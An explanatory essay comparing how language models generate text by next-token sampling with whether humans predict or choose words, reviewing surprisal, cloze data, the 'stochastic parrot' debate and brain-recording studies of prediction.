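# Next-token prediction, human communication and what counts as a correct reply

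## Next-token prediction and the terms of the comparison

A large language model is the program behind a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. It writes a reply one piece of text at a time. At each step, it gives a probability to every piece that could come next, one piece is added to the end, and the process repeats. People draw different conclusions from this. One person calls the chatbot a next-word guesser and concludes that it isn't really talking to anybody. Another answers that people guess their way through sentences too, so the charge proves nothing. A third thinks both are confused and argues that a conversation has no correct next word, so a system that learned to predict one cannot be doing what speakers do.

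Critics who say that language models merely guess the next token call them "stochastic parrots" or "spicy autocomplete". In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the journalist Kelsey Piper complains that the press is eager to print this claim. Piper classes it as "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims that are rarely technically false but still mislead well-informed readers. In the essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, Scott Alexander defends the reply that people predict too, arguing that the description fits a person wherever it fits an AI.

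Much of the disagreement comes from the word "prediction", which is used for at least four different things. Telling them apart requires some knowledge of how language models work and of three measures that psycholinguists (who study how people process language) use for how expected a word is.

### How a language model produces text

Software first splits the text into tokens, usually words or parts of words, and replaces each one with a number. Barolo (2026), in *From Tokens To Agents*, puts a typical vocabulary at 50,000 to 200,000 tokens, most of them whole words and about 30 to 40 per cent fragments. Until recently, models could not count the r's in "strawberry" because they received the word as tokens rather than as a string of letters.

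Before any next token is selected, the network uses the tokens so far to compute a next-token distribution, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability, with the probabilities adding up to one. In Barolo's illustration, a model might follow "The study found that" with 8 per cent for "participants", 6 for "women", 5 for "men", 3 for "students", and smaller and smaller probabilities for thousands of others.

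The model supplies a whole probability distribution over possible next tokens. Picking one token from it is a separate step with its own rules, and many accounts leave it out. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, therefore warns against the phrase "predict the next best word". To illustrate the usual rule, Aboulalaâ divides a line of length one into pieces, each as long as its token's probability, and throws a dart at the line at random. If the most likely token has probability 0.45, its piece covers 45 per cent of the line, and the dart lands elsewhere 55 per cent of the time. Everything the model has learned about language is in the lengths of the pieces, since the throw itself is random.

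Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token instead of drawing one at random, and it tends to give flat text that falls into loops. Random drawing would almost never produce the same text. If the top token has probability 0.45 at each of seven steps, random drawing picks it all seven times about once in 270 tries. But drawing from the unmodified distribution can produce absurd tokens. Each one is very unlikely, but there are tens of thousands of them, and if together they hold 3 per cent of the probability at each step, a reply of 500 tokens is almost certain to contain at least one.

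Developers usually reshape the distribution before a token is drawn. A setting called temperature widens or narrows the gap between likely and unlikely tokens. Nucleus sampling keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold such as 95 per cent. The Chinese developer DeepSeek reports a temperature of 0.6 with that 95 per cent threshold. According to Aboulalaâ, several frontier models now reject user attempts to change these settings.

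The system adds the chosen token to the text, the network computes a new distribution for the longer text, and the process repeats until the system draws a special token that marks the end. Each new distribution depends on the tokens already drawn, so two runs on the same question can produce very different replies. The chatbots people argue about mostly generate text this way, one token at a time. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (2025) surveys systems that instead generate several tokens at once or make a plan before they write.

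The probabilities come from training. Pretraining adjusts the network's internal numbers over trillions of tokens of existing text, so that the token that came next becomes more probable. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably follow instructions. Post-training adjusts the network again, using example replies, human preferences or checked outcomes, and turns the base model into an assistant.

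### Surprisal, entropy and cloze probability

Some next words are easier to predict than others. In a made-up example, the word after "I sat on a" is "chair" with probability 1/2, "bench" with probability 1/4, and "sofa" or "stool" with probability 1/8 each. After "I saw a", 64 nouns are equally likely, including "chair".

The surprisal of a word *w* in a context *c* is the negative logarithm of its probability there:

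surprisal(*w* | *c*) = −log₂ p(*w* | *c*)

Surprisal is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. After "I sat on a", "chair" has a surprisal of 1 bit and "stool" has a surprisal of 3 bits. After "I saw a", "chair" has a surprisal of 6 bits.

Entropy is the average surprisal over all the words that could come next, each weighted by its probability:

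H(*c*) = Σ p(*w* | *c*) × surprisal(*w* | *c*)

For "I sat on a" this gives ½×1 + ¼×2 + ⅛×3 + ⅛×3 = 1.75 bits. For "I saw a" it gives 6 bits. Surprisal measures how unexpected a particular word is, while entropy measures how uncertain the next word is in a given context. Real distributions give unlikely words a small probability, so a high-surprisal word can occur in a low-entropy context, as in "I sat on a hedgehog". Entropy also varies with context in language models. Aboulalaâ contrasts "The capital of France is", where the distribution has one sharp peak, with "The story begins with", where it is flat and a great many tokens are plausible.

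The cloze probability of a word is the share of people who supply it when asked to continue an unfinished sentence. *Clozing the Gap* (Nair and Oh, 2026) describes a set of sentences in which the same word is easy, moderately hard or hard to guess. In one trio, ordered from easiest to hardest, the word "glasses" completes "Her vision is terrible and she has to wear ...", "She looks very different when she has to wear ..." and "Her mother was adamant that she has to wear ...". Across 216 such trios, with about 90 people answering for each sentence, people supplied the target word roughly 91, 20 and 1 per cent of the time, which is about 0.1, 2.3 and 6.6 bits of surprisal.

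People can give different answers without making mistakes. In *surprisal is Not a Theory*, Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026) list the most common endings for "He hated bees and feared encountering a ..." as "hive", "swarm", "bee" and "nest", all of which make sense.

A cloze figure describes a group of people, which matters when comparing it with a model's distribution. Kuperberg and Jaeger (2015), in *What do we mean by prediction in language comprehension?*, take a context where 55 per cent of people give one word, 25 per cent another and 20 per cent a third. Some researchers think each reader expects all three words at once, with about those strengths. Others think a reader expects one word at a time, starting with the most likely, and that the percentages come from averaging over people and occasions. We can't tell which view is right from cloze data alone. This ambiguity doesn't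 arise with a language model, because one network computes the whole distribution at once.

Cloze figures are also coarse. After "I purchased a ...", "banana" is surely more likely than "cassowary", but Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, point out that measuring a difference between two rarely chosen words would take many millions of participants. A model can immediately give a probability for any word, so researchers often use model surprisal as a stand-in, though an imperfect one. When Buxó-Lugo and colleagues compared three small models with human completions of some 3,000 sentences, the best rank correlation between model and human probabilities was about 0.45, where 1 would mean the same ordering. The agreement was weakest for the words that few people chose.

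### Four things that "prediction" can name

Kuperberg and Jaeger found that even specialists in language comprehension argued at cross-purposes because they meant different things by "prediction". Some meant a definite guess, but in its minimal sense prediction requires only that the context has changed the state of the reader's language system before the next word arrives. The word is used even more broadly in arguments about language models.

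In everyday use, "prediction" means forecasting, or expecting what someone else will say before they say it. A listener who finishes a friend's sentence is forecasting, and we can check the forecast against the word the friend was going to say. People are rather bad at forecasting running text. *Language Models Are Better than Humans at Next-Token Prediction* (2024) tested people and language models on web pages. One experiment measured how often the top guess was right, and another measured how much probability was given to the token that came next. People did worse than relatively small models on both measures. Deliberate guesses may understate how well readers predict without noticing. Still, people who do badly on these tests talk perfectly well, so talking well can't require being good at this kind of forecasting.

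Prediction can also be a way of learning. The learner makes a prediction, compares it with what happened, and adjusts to do better next time. Pretraining works this way. Alexander compares it to predictive coding, the neuroscience theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and rewires itself to reduce the error, and calls the match close but inexact. Alexander's more useful point is that knowing how a system learned isn't enough to know what it does when it runs. For example, evolution shaped people by their success at reproducing, but people doing arithmetic aren't thinking about reproduction.

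Choosing one's own next word differs from predicting it, because there is no independent next word for the choice to match. If a speaker chooses "bench" rather than "chair", the next word is "bench". McGoldrick (2026), in *Stop Thinking of LLMs as Next-Token Predictors*, explains the difference with two chess programs. One has learned from a database of grandmasters' games and outputs the move a grandmaster would most likely play. The other, an idealised engine, has explored every possible game and plays the move most likely to win. Both output one move at a time, but it would be strange to call the engine a next-move predictor. McGoldrick argues that post-training makes language models more like the engine, because some of it rewards whole stretches of the model's own text for their outcome, with no existing text to match. Many engineers still say "prediction", since machine learning uses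 the word for almost any probabilistic output. Choosing can also involve forecasting consequences, as when the engine estimates who will win, but the move it plays is still a choice.

An outside observer can assign probabilities to anyone's output. Someone who recorded a shop assistant for a month might find that "hello" opens seven exchanges in ten and "good morning" two. Those figures could be accurate, and useful for predicting the next greeting, without playing any part in how the assistant greets people. Anything that varies can be described this way, including the weather. So the fact that statisticians can model human speech as a probability distribution doesn't show that speakers consult one. In a language model, by contrast, the network computes a probability distribution over the next token, and the software draws the token from it.

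People on both sides of the dispute switch between these meanings. Someone who calls a chatbot a guesser usually applies a fact about pretraining to the replies of a system that has since had other training. Someone who answers that people guess too tends to cite evidence that listeners forecast, or the theory that brains learn by forecasting, and then draw a conclusion about how speakers choose their words. The objection that there is no correct next word applies most strongly to choosing, because forecasting always has a correct answer of a kind, the word that actually came next.

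### Comprehension, production and communication

Comprehension means working out the message from someone else's words, and production means finding words for a message of one's own. A listener can wait for the next word and lose only a moment, but a speaker has to come up with it to keep talking.

Much of the evidence that people predict language comes from comprehension. Readers spend less time on expected words, and in the studies that Kuperberg and Jaeger review, these words also produce a smaller N400, an electrical response in the brain. These findings bear on what readers expect but don't directly show where a speaker's words come from. The cloze task is less clearly a test of comprehension, because people produce a word to fill in a blank. They can also take their time, and Nair and Oh note that the task may call on different processes from the rapid expectations of ordinary reading.

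A language model has no clear division between reading and writing, because the same network processes the user's message and generates the reply. At every position in both, it can compute a probability distribution over the next token. The user's tokens are already given, while the software has to draw each token of the reply from the distribution.

A workable definition of communication is that one party's words reach another, and what the other then believes, asks or does depends on what the words mean. A friend giving directions communicates in this sense. So does a recorded voice announcing that the train leaves from platform four, whether one credits the meaning to the recording, the railway company or the person who once read out the numbers. This definition avoids settling the dispute about language models in advance. A narrower one that requires a speaker who means something might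 exclude the models before anyone examines them, while a broader one that counts any passing of signals would include them automatically, along with a thermostat connected to a boiler.

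## The argument that people also guess the next word

Bender, Gebru and colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (March 2021). They described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" based on how likely the forms are to combine, without regard to what they mean. ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) Their example was OpenAI's GPT-3, which continued a prompt about a Russian mercenary group with several fluent questions and answers. They also argued that people who talk to each other intend to convey something and keep track of what the other person knows, and that nothing in a model's training text could have taught it to do that.

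On 4 December 2022, four days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, reports the reply of Emily Bender, the linguist who coined the phrase: people want so badly to believe the models are intelligent that they devalue themselves to match. Her reply addresses why people say such things but doesn't settle whether Altman was right. The Computer History Museum's *Parrots vs. Sparks* (2025) introduces a public debate between Bender and Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI on whether chatbots understand anything. Bender (2026), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*, lists the "computational metaphor" first among the ways AI work dehumanises people.

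Altman's tweet gave no reasons, but other people have supplied some. Spelled out, the argument runs like this:

1. Brains learn by predicting what comes next and correcting their mistakes.
2. Listeners and readers predict upcoming words.
3. Speakers pick their words with the same machinery that listeners use to predict them.
4. So human speech is next-word prediction too.

The conclusion is the equivalence claim: human speech is next-word prediction in the same sense as a language model's output.

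People disagree about how much of learning is prediction. At a 2022 panel that Weil describes, the Stanford computational linguist Christopher Manning said that children's language learning is "self-supervised", like a language model's, which means the speech they hear supplies both the question and the answer. Bender said that children learn in relationship with the people who look after them. Felin and Holweg (2024), in *Theory Is All You Need*, object more broadly that people reason from theories about causes, which differs from predicting from data. But the argument requires only that prediction be one important way brains learn.

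There is good evidence that listeners predict words, but people and models do so very differently. Oh and Linzen point out that as models have got better at predicting the next word, they have got worse at explaining how people read.

The argument depends mostly on the claim that speakers choose their own words with the same machinery they use to predict other people's. Knowing what someone else is about to say doesn't give a person anything to say. A passenger who takes the same bus every day can anticipate every turn, which would help them drive the route but not decide where to go on a day off. Similarly, a speaker might decide what to say by some other means and then use predictions about words to get the sentence out quickly. Only experiments on people who are speaking can show how much prediction contributes to speech.

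### Alexander's argument about levels

Scott Alexander's 2026 version of the argument assumes only that brains learn by predicting. *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares people and AIs level by level. The outermost level is whatever designed the learner, which is evolution for people and a company that wants to make money for AIs. At the next level, brains learn by predicting sense data, and networks learn by predicting tokens. This learning builds up knowledge of how the world works, such as the fact that tigers pounce. The innermost level consists of the strange low-level mechanisms that store and use this knowledge.

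On this account, "next-token predictor" describes the process that shaped the system, not what the system does inside. Alexander suggests, while admitting that he is oversimplifying, that a child learns to add partly because only addition correctly predicts the teacher's next word after "three plus three is". A child who learned this way would still be doing addition when answering the teacher.

Alexander's best example is predicting where a line of text will break, which is next-token prediction because the line break is itself a token. Researchers at Anthropic found that their model Claude does this by tracking how many characters the line already has, rather than by looking up how often a break follows the last word. The network places the count along a spiral-like curve in six dimensions and rotates the curve to compare the count with the expected length of the line. This takes fewer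 features than having one for every possible count, which would require 100 for a line of 100 characters, and it is more precise than a single feature that grows with the count. Alexander found a rough counterpart in the brain, where the cells that track a person's location seem to use a high-dimensional doughnut shape.

This is enough to refute the "just" in "just a next-token predictor". A brain trained to predict sense data can still do sums, so critics can't conclude that a system does nothing inside but guess tokens merely because it was trained to predict them.

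But refuting a bad argument that two systems differ doesn't prove that they're alike. A network that forecasts rainfall also learns by prediction, and nobody concludes that it resembles a person or a chatbot. What a system learns to do depends on what it had to predict, what data it had and what it was made of. Alexander accepts that there will be "some algorithmic differences" between people and AIs and that some might be important. Researchers have already found candidates. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports a brain-imaging study which suggests that people and language models organise meaning differently when it depends on word order, as in "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog".

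Alexander also makes the bolder claim that an AI isn't a next-token predictor on the levels where a person isn't one. This may be false on at least one level, because a language model's software still draws every token from a next-token distribution after training has ended. A speaker might have something equivalent, but we can't tell from an argument about how brains learn.

### Barenholtz's stronger claim

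The cognitive scientist Elan Barenholtz goes much further in *LLMs show language does not describe reality* (2026). Barenholtz thinks language models have shown that human language is "autogenerative", meaning that it contains enough structure to continue itself. A model has never seen anything red. It has learned only where "red" tends to fall in relation to "blood", "firetruck", "angry" and every other word, yet it can talk. Similarly, if archaeologists found clay tablets in an unknown script and someone wrote an algorithm that worked out the right side of each tablet from the left, people would learn something remarkable about the symbols without yet knowing what they meant.

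Barenholtz then applies this to people, saying in the podcast *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, from Thoughtforms Life, that when we talk, "we're producing the next word based on what came before". On this view, the senses give the language system input, much as a user's prompt does for a chatbot. If a friend walks in, sight passes on that information, and the language system then continues by its own logic. Replying to readers online, Barenholtz wrote that "human language is also an LLM", existing alongside a feeling, animal intelligence. The published version is more cautious. Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, quote Barenholtz as saying that the brain isn't literally a language model but may exploit the same predictive structure.

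Barenholtz's main evidence is that words alone contain everything needed to generate more words, which would be "extremely surprising" if people produced language by some other mechanism, such as rules of grammar or links to the world. Barenholtz adds that people speak and understand incrementally, and that predictable words take them less effort. Some mistakes also look like those of a system that works from left to right. In "The key to the cabinets are missing", for example, the verb agrees with the nearby plural "cabinets" instead of its subject, "key". Brain scans also show similarities to the internal states of language models.

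The argument from sufficiency is weaker than it looks. With a long enough record of the tides in a harbour, one can predict the next high tide from the record alone, even though the tides are caused mainly by the pull of the Moon. Likewise, if people spoke by planning sentences, following grammar and looking at the world, their text would still be full of regularities that a good enough learner could pick up. *If language is for communication, what does that imply about LLMs?* offers another reason to expect such regularities. Speech comes out one piece at a time, so a language that evolved for communication would probably have a structure that makes the next piece easy to predict. Neither explanation requires speakers to generate words the way a model does.

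In the Thoughtforms Life conversation, Barenholtz also grants that a system could exploit the structure of language without going token by token, by producing many tokens at once as diffusion models do. This seriously weakens the argument, because the success of language models is then evidence that the structure exists, but not of the order in which a speaker uses it. Barenholtz's belief that people go word by word needs support from evidence about people.

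We often begin sentences without knowing how they will end, but that doesn't show that we are only guessing the next word. Someone can start complaining about the neighbours' dog with no idea what the last word will be and still know that the complaint is about the dog. The incremental effects are also compatible with having a message in mind, because a person who has settled on a message still has to produce the words in order.

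Some critics reject the picture of language behind the claim. Birhane and McGann (2024), in *Large Models of What?*, deny that a natural language is a distinct and complete thing whose essential characteristics a model could capture. Bishop and Cowley are more sympathetic, but they place the predictive structure in the written record of past conversations. On their view, that structure can't explain even the simplest communicative act, such as saying "boo" to a goose. Barenholtz's readers raised the more basic question of whether the human "token" is a speech sound, a word or something else. Barenholtz replied that there was no answer yet but that the details might not matter much. They matter for testing the claim, because a system that chooses one sound at a time would make different mistakes and pause in different places from one that chooses whole phrases.

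The claim may still turn out to be right. In *Why Neuroscientists Should Take Transformers Seriously*, Neuroskeptic (2026) argues that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are the best computational models we have of human language and reasoning. The essay also quotes two researchers who observe that few neurobiologists use the transformer as a template for how the brain computes. Someone could still find a connection between transformers and the brain, but nobody should treat it as established.

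Alexander and Barenholtz both argue that people predict too, but they disagree fundamentally about the role of world models. Alexander thinks that learning to predict gives both people and AIs a model of the world. Barenholtz thinks that language needs no such model, and titled a February 2026 essay "The End of the World (Models)". Barenholtz makes the strongest version of the argument, but dislikes the word "predict" because it suggests an outside event that the prediction has to match. In Barenholtz's view, a speaker is continuing a sequence in a useful way, which is closer to choosing than to forecasting.

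### Why next-word probabilities fit any speaker

There is one reading on which the equivalence claim is certainly true, but it's too easy. A next-token probability, in the notation of *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026), is P(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ), where each *x* is a token. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole text. For a text of *n* words,

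p(w₁, …, wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁) = ∏ p(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. It holds for every probability distribution over sequences of words, whatever produces the sequences.

Imagine a café customer who picks whole sentences at random. Before speaking, the customer spins a wheel that lands on "I want tea" with probability 0.5, "I want coffee" with probability 0.3 and "Give me tea" with probability 0.2. We can work out the next-word probabilities from these numbers:

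- The first word is "I" with probability 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8, and "Give" with probability 0.2.
- After "I", the word "want" is certain. After "Give", so is "me", and after "Give me", so is "tea".
- After "I want", the word "tea" has probability 0.5 ÷ 0.8 = 0.625, and "coffee" has probability 0.3 ÷ 0.8 = 0.375.

Multiplying the next-word probabilities along the first sentence gives 0.8 × 1 × 0.625 = 0.5, as it should. These probabilities are exactly right, but the customer never chose a word, because the wheel chose the whole sentence.

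A second customer could have no sentence in mind and draw each word from the probabilities in the list. This customer would say the same three sentences just as often as the first, so one couldn't tell them apart even from a million recorded orders each. One would have to look inside their heads or interfere. If a waiter interrupted after "I want", for instance, only the first customer would already have settled on a drink.

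The arithmetic also works backwards. The last word is "tea" with probability 0.7, and given that, the word before it is "want" with probability 0.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.71. These previous-word probabilities also reproduce the customer's orders perfectly, but that doesn't show that the customer talks from right to left.

So the fact that next-word probabilities fit human speech is no evidence that people produce it word by word. The example also suggests that a system can emit one word at a time and still take the rest of the sentence into account. The second customer has no sentence in mind, but the 0.8 for "I" is the sum of the probabilities of two complete sentences, so it already reflects how they end. A language model's next-token distribution can also depend on how the text is likely to continue.

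### Acting to make a prediction come true

Active inference, a theory developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and colleagues, gives a different account of speaking as prediction. In predictive coding, the brain corrects its expectations to fit its sensations. Active inference adds that the brain can act to change the sensations instead. To raise an arm, the brain predicts the feeling of a raised arm. The arm is still down, so the prediction is wrong, and reflexes move the arm until the prediction is right. Applied to speech, the theory implies that a customer predicts the sound and feel of saying "tea", and the tongue and lips then move to make the prediction true.

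Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google relies on a similar idea in Antikythera's *Transformers*. He says the point of intelligence is to predict the future, "including one's own future actions". He describes language as a way of acting through other people, since asking for the salt gets someone to pass it, and as rich enough to represent everything that people perceive and do. He concludes that we shouldn't be surprised if a network trained to predict words appears to be intelligent, or is. This conclusion depends heavily on the first premise, which assumes that deciding what to do is a kind of prediction.

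The trouble is that the theory has to put people's goals into their predictions. Suppose that our customer has ordered coffee on nine mornings out of ten but wants tea today. Anyone forecasting from past orders would say "coffee". For active inference to explain why the customer says "tea", the customer's brain has to predict "tea", and it predicts "tea" because that is what the customer wants. There is a standard way to convert wants into probabilities. If u(o) measures how much someone wants an outcome *o*, then

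p(o) = exp(u(o)) ÷ Σ exp(u(o′))

where the sum runs over all the possible outcomes. If the customer's desire for tea is 2 and for coffee 0, the formula gives tea a probability of about 0.88 and coffee about 0.12. These numbers add up to one like any other probabilities, but they record what the customer wants. They aren't an estimate of what the customer usually does.

This formula can restate any set of wants as predictions. The claim that people do what they predict therefore can't turn out to be false unless there is some independent way to find out what the brain predicts. Clark's *Surfing Uncertainty* (2016) has a section called "Doing Without Cost Functions" (a cost function scores how bad each outcome is). A critic making this objection would say that the costs are still there, in the expectations.

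In *The Physics of 'As If'*, Friston writes that a creature gathering evidence for its own model of the world may look "as if" it is making simplifying approximations. An "as if" description can be accurate even when the creature carries out no such calculation, just as next-word probabilities accurately describe the customer with the wheel.

Active inference implies something that experiments could test, which is that the brain's signals to the muscles carry expected sensations and not commands, as in older theories. If that's right, it explains how a speaker pronounces "tea" but not how the speaker decided on tea. It also makes people less like language models in one respect. A person can reduce prediction error by changing the world, but a network in pretraining can only change its predictions, because the text is fixed. When a trained model writes a reply, the software doesn't check the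 chosen token against any expected sensation.

### Three strengths of the equivalence claim

Apart from a trivial reading, the claim that people also predict the next word has a weak, a middle and a strong version. Alexander's argument requires only the weak version. Barenholtz defends something close to the strong one. In the middle version, prediction plays a real part in speaking, but something else determines what to say.

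| Strength | What it says | Evidence it would need | What would not be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Learning by prediction helped to shape both human speakers and language models. | People's language changes when their predictions fail, and these changes account for a substantial part of what they learn. | Adults predict words while they read. |
| Middle | Speakers use the machinery that predicts other people's words to help find their own, once they have something to say. | Disrupting or altering a speaker's predictions changes which words the speaker produces, or how easily. | Listeners predict words, or the same brain areas are active in listening and speaking. |
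| Strong | Speakers choose each word from a set of next-word probabilities, given the earlier words and the situation, as a language model's software does. | Measurements during speech show such probabilities in the speaker, and changing them changes the word that comes out, with no separate choice of sentence or message doing the work. | Next-word probabilities fit recorded speech, or language models write fluent text. |

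## Whether listeners predict the next word

The argument that people also guess the next word relies on the premise that listeners and readers predict upcoming words. This is the argument's best supported premise, and psychologists have been gathering evidence for it since about 1980. But the evidence is much better for some versions of the premise than for others. A predictable word can be easier to understand even if the listener didn't have that word in mind before hearing it.

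### Why predictable words are easier

People read predictable words faster, and these words produce a smaller N400, a brain response about 400 milliseconds after a word begins. Chiu, Hubbard and Federmeier (2026), in *Probing Prediction‐Related Processes in Language Using an EEG Word Stem Completion Paradigm*, describe a separate response, the anterior positivity, that appears when a word violates a prediction. Yacovone, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Eat Ceke*, consider it well established that people predict during comprehension, but still unclear whether they routinely predict particular words and sounds or only the gist of what's coming.

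*Prediction in reading*, a review of the research, contrasts two accounts of how a word's probability affects its reading time. On a linear account, raising the probability from 0.5 to 1 should save a reader ten times as much time as raising it from 0.05 to 0.1. On a logarithmic account, both changes should save the same time, because each doubles the probability and so lowers surprisal by one bit. In *Large-scale evidence for logarithmic effects of word predictability on reading time*, Shain, Meister and colleagues (2024) compared the accounts on several sets of reading data and found a logarithmic effect.

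Shain and colleagues link the logarithmic effect to a view in which the reader keeps several interpretations of the sentence open and does some work to revise them as each word arrives. The effect counts against a simpler view, in which the reader predicts one word and saves time whenever the prediction is right. If readers predicted each word in proportion to its probability, the average time saved would rise linearly with that probability.

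A made-up example shows why that work might match surprisal. Suppose a reader considers eight interpretations of a sentence equally likely, and each one determines the next word. The word that arrives fits only two of them, so its probability was 2/8 and its surprisal is 2 bits. The reader now has to raise the probability of each remaining interpretation from 1/8 to 1/2, a factor of four, which is also 2 bits. So surprisal can measure how much readers have to change their minds about the sentence, even if they never thought of the word beforehand.

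Reading times and the N400 are also measured after the word appears, which is too late to show what the reader expected. Words that are easy to predict are usually also easy to fit into the sentence, so a reader can process them easily without having predicted them. Schönmann, Szewczyk and colleagues (2026) point out in *Stimulus dependencies—rather than next-word prediction—can explain pre-onset brain encoding* that surprisal began as a measure of how hard a word is to fit into a sentence's grammar, not of prediction.

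Some experiments have therefore looked for signs of a word before it appears. *Hyper-speed meaning and form predictions* describes one by Wang and colleagues, who used sentences that led people to expect either an animate or an inanimate noun. Before the noun appeared, brain activity was more similar across sentences when people expected an animate noun than when they expected an inanimate one. *Prediction During Within- and Cross-Language Phrase Comprehension* describes another experiment, in which Grisoni, Boux and Pulvermüller found a larger brain response in the 200 milliseconds before a noun when the sentence made that noun highly predictable.

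These results suggest that people sometimes anticipate at least some features of a word. But the experimenters wrote sentences that made a particular kind of word very likely, and most sentences don't do that.

### Brain activity before the word arrives

In *Shared computational principles for language processing in humans and deep language models*, Goldstein, Zada and colleagues (2022) investigated whether people also predict words in ordinary listening. They first asked fifty people to guess each word in the transcript of a 30-minute podcast from the ten words before it. Participants guessed correctly 28 per cent of the time on average, compared with 6 per cent for always guessing "the". More than 70 per cent of participants guessed correctly for only about 600 of the 5,113 words.

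Nine people with epilepsy then listened to the podcast while electrodes recorded directly from their brains. Nobody told them to predict anything. The researchers represented each word by a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for words with similar uses. For each moment before and after a word began, they fitted a regression that estimated the brain signal from the word's vector, and tested it on words left out of the fitting. The estimates beat chance as early as 800 milliseconds before the word began, or about two words earlier at the podcast's pace. Goldstein and colleagues concluded that the brain constantly predicts the next word, as a language model does.

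The researchers tried to rule out the relation between neighbouring words as the cause. They replaced the vectors with random ones, which identify each word but carry no other information, and removed pairs of words that recurred in the story. The effect remained. They also looked at cases where GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, had guessed wrong. Before the word began, the brain signal matched GPT-2's wrong guess, and afterwards it matched the word that people heard. The results were similar with wrong guesses made by people.

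Schönmann and colleagues found a simpler explanation for the early match. When a listener has just heard "Sherlock" and is about to hear "Holmes", the listener's brain is still responding to "Sherlock". The word before "Holmes" is probably "Sherlock", so a regression can use "Holmes" to match the brain signal before "Holmes" is heard, even if the listener expects nothing.

To test this, they first reproduced the effect in magnetic brain recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of Sherlock Holmes stories. They then repeated the analysis, replacing the brain signal first with the vectors of the words in the story and later with the sound of the audiobook. The vector of an upcoming word matched the earlier sounds better than chance, and the match was better when the upcoming word was predictable. Goldstein and colleagues had found both patterns in the brain, but because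 an audio recording can't predict anything, the patterns can arise without prediction.

The effect in the audio recording survived the usual corrections. Removing repeated pairs of words did not eliminate it. A stricter method subtracts from each word's vector whatever the previous word's vector predicts. After this, the vectors no longer matched one another, but they still matched the earlier sounds. For example, the corrected vector for "Holmes" still identifies the word, and "Holmes" tends to follow "Sherlock", so the vector can still be matched to the sound of "Sherlock". Schönmann and colleagues got the same results with the podcast from the original experiment. The brain effect also survives these corrections, but that doesn't show that it comes from prediction.

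Recordings of another 27 people, who heard computer-generated speech, support the same conclusion. Their brain signals showed no reliable advantage for predictable words, and the advantage was also missing from the sound of the speech. The brain effect might be missing because there was less data for each listener, but Schönmann and colleagues think it more likely that the brain signals simply reflected the patterns in what people heard.

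The result about wrong guesses may have the same weakness, though it looks harder to explain away. GPT-2 and people both base their guesses on the preceding words, so even a wrong guess carries information about those words. If the story continues "Sherlock said", a wrong guess of "Holmes" is a better clue to "Sherlock" than the real word "said". A regression could then use the wrong guess to match the brain's response to "Sherlock", and the match would look like prediction. One way to check would be to test whether the wrong guesses also match the audio recording.

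Listeners may still predict the next word despite these results, and Schönmann and colleagues say they aren't questioning the role of prediction in language. In the stricter test they propose, the brain signal must match an upcoming word better than the words and sounds already heard do. Their own data didn't pass, but magnetic recordings are noisy, and electrodes placed directly on the brain might do better. In a commentary (*Language Models*), Antonello recommends adding experiments that can establish causes, because studies of this kind only find correlations.

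### A second reanalysis and its critics

*Reassessing prediction in the brain*, a preprint from researchers at the Donders Institute in Nijmegen and elsewhere, tests advance activation more directly. The researchers also found that brain activity before a word matches the word's vector, even after correcting for related neighbours. They then asked whether this activity resembles the brain's response to hearing the word. If a listener who expects "tea" activates the usual response to "tea" early, a regression fitted to the later response should also work on the earlier activity. They found no stable overlap between the two.

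Their second test added the next word's vector to a regression that already included the current word's vector. If the brain represents the next word in advance, the extra vector should improve the match while people are still hearing the current word. The extra vector made no difference until people heard the next word.

In comments eLife published with the preprint, one reviewer objected that a prediction needn't look like the brain's response to the word itself. The brain might represent an expectation in a more abstract or compressed form, such as a set of likely meanings, and convert it when the word arrives. On this view, the first test rules out only one strong kind of prediction, in which the brain reproduces its later response ahead of time. The authors accepted this but replied that the second test doesn't depend on the form of the prediction, as long as a linear regression can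 detect it.

Another reviewer doubted the data because the researchers had left out words that the language model splits into several tokens, which may have skewed the sample towards short, common words such as "the" and "of". They had also given the model only 50 tokens of context, less than earlier studies used, and reported few measures of how reliable the results were. The researchers have promised to address these points in a revision. The second test is still a problem for the claim that listeners constantly activate the next word, but its failure to find an effect is less convincing because the sample may have missed longer and more meaningful words.

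### Phrases and misread sentences

Evidence also suggests that listeners don't predict equally well throughout a sentence. *Chunking Constrains Prediction during Language Comprehension* (Zou, Poeppel and Ding, 2025) measured how strongly the brain responds to the surprisal of each morpheme, the smallest unit of meaning ("dogs" has two, "dog" and "-s"). In three experiments with magnetic recordings, the response was stronger for morphemes inside a phrase than for those across a phrase boundary. It also depended on how certain the boundary was. Electrode recordings of people listening to English stories showed the same pattern.

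In "the old dog slept by the door", for example, "dog" belongs to a phrase that has already started, while "slept" begins a new one. The first word of a phrase is often hard to guess, but that alone wouldn't explain the result, because surprisal already measures that difficulty. The brain's response seems to follow surprisal less closely when a phrase has just ended.

ESI (2026), a research institute in Frankfurt that took part in the work, explains this as a compromise between accurate prediction and limited working memory, and announced that the brain isn't a "next-word-prediction" machine. That claim goes a little beyond the evidence, because people could still be predicting words across a phrase boundary, only less precisely. But a language model doesn't make this compromise when a phrase ends.

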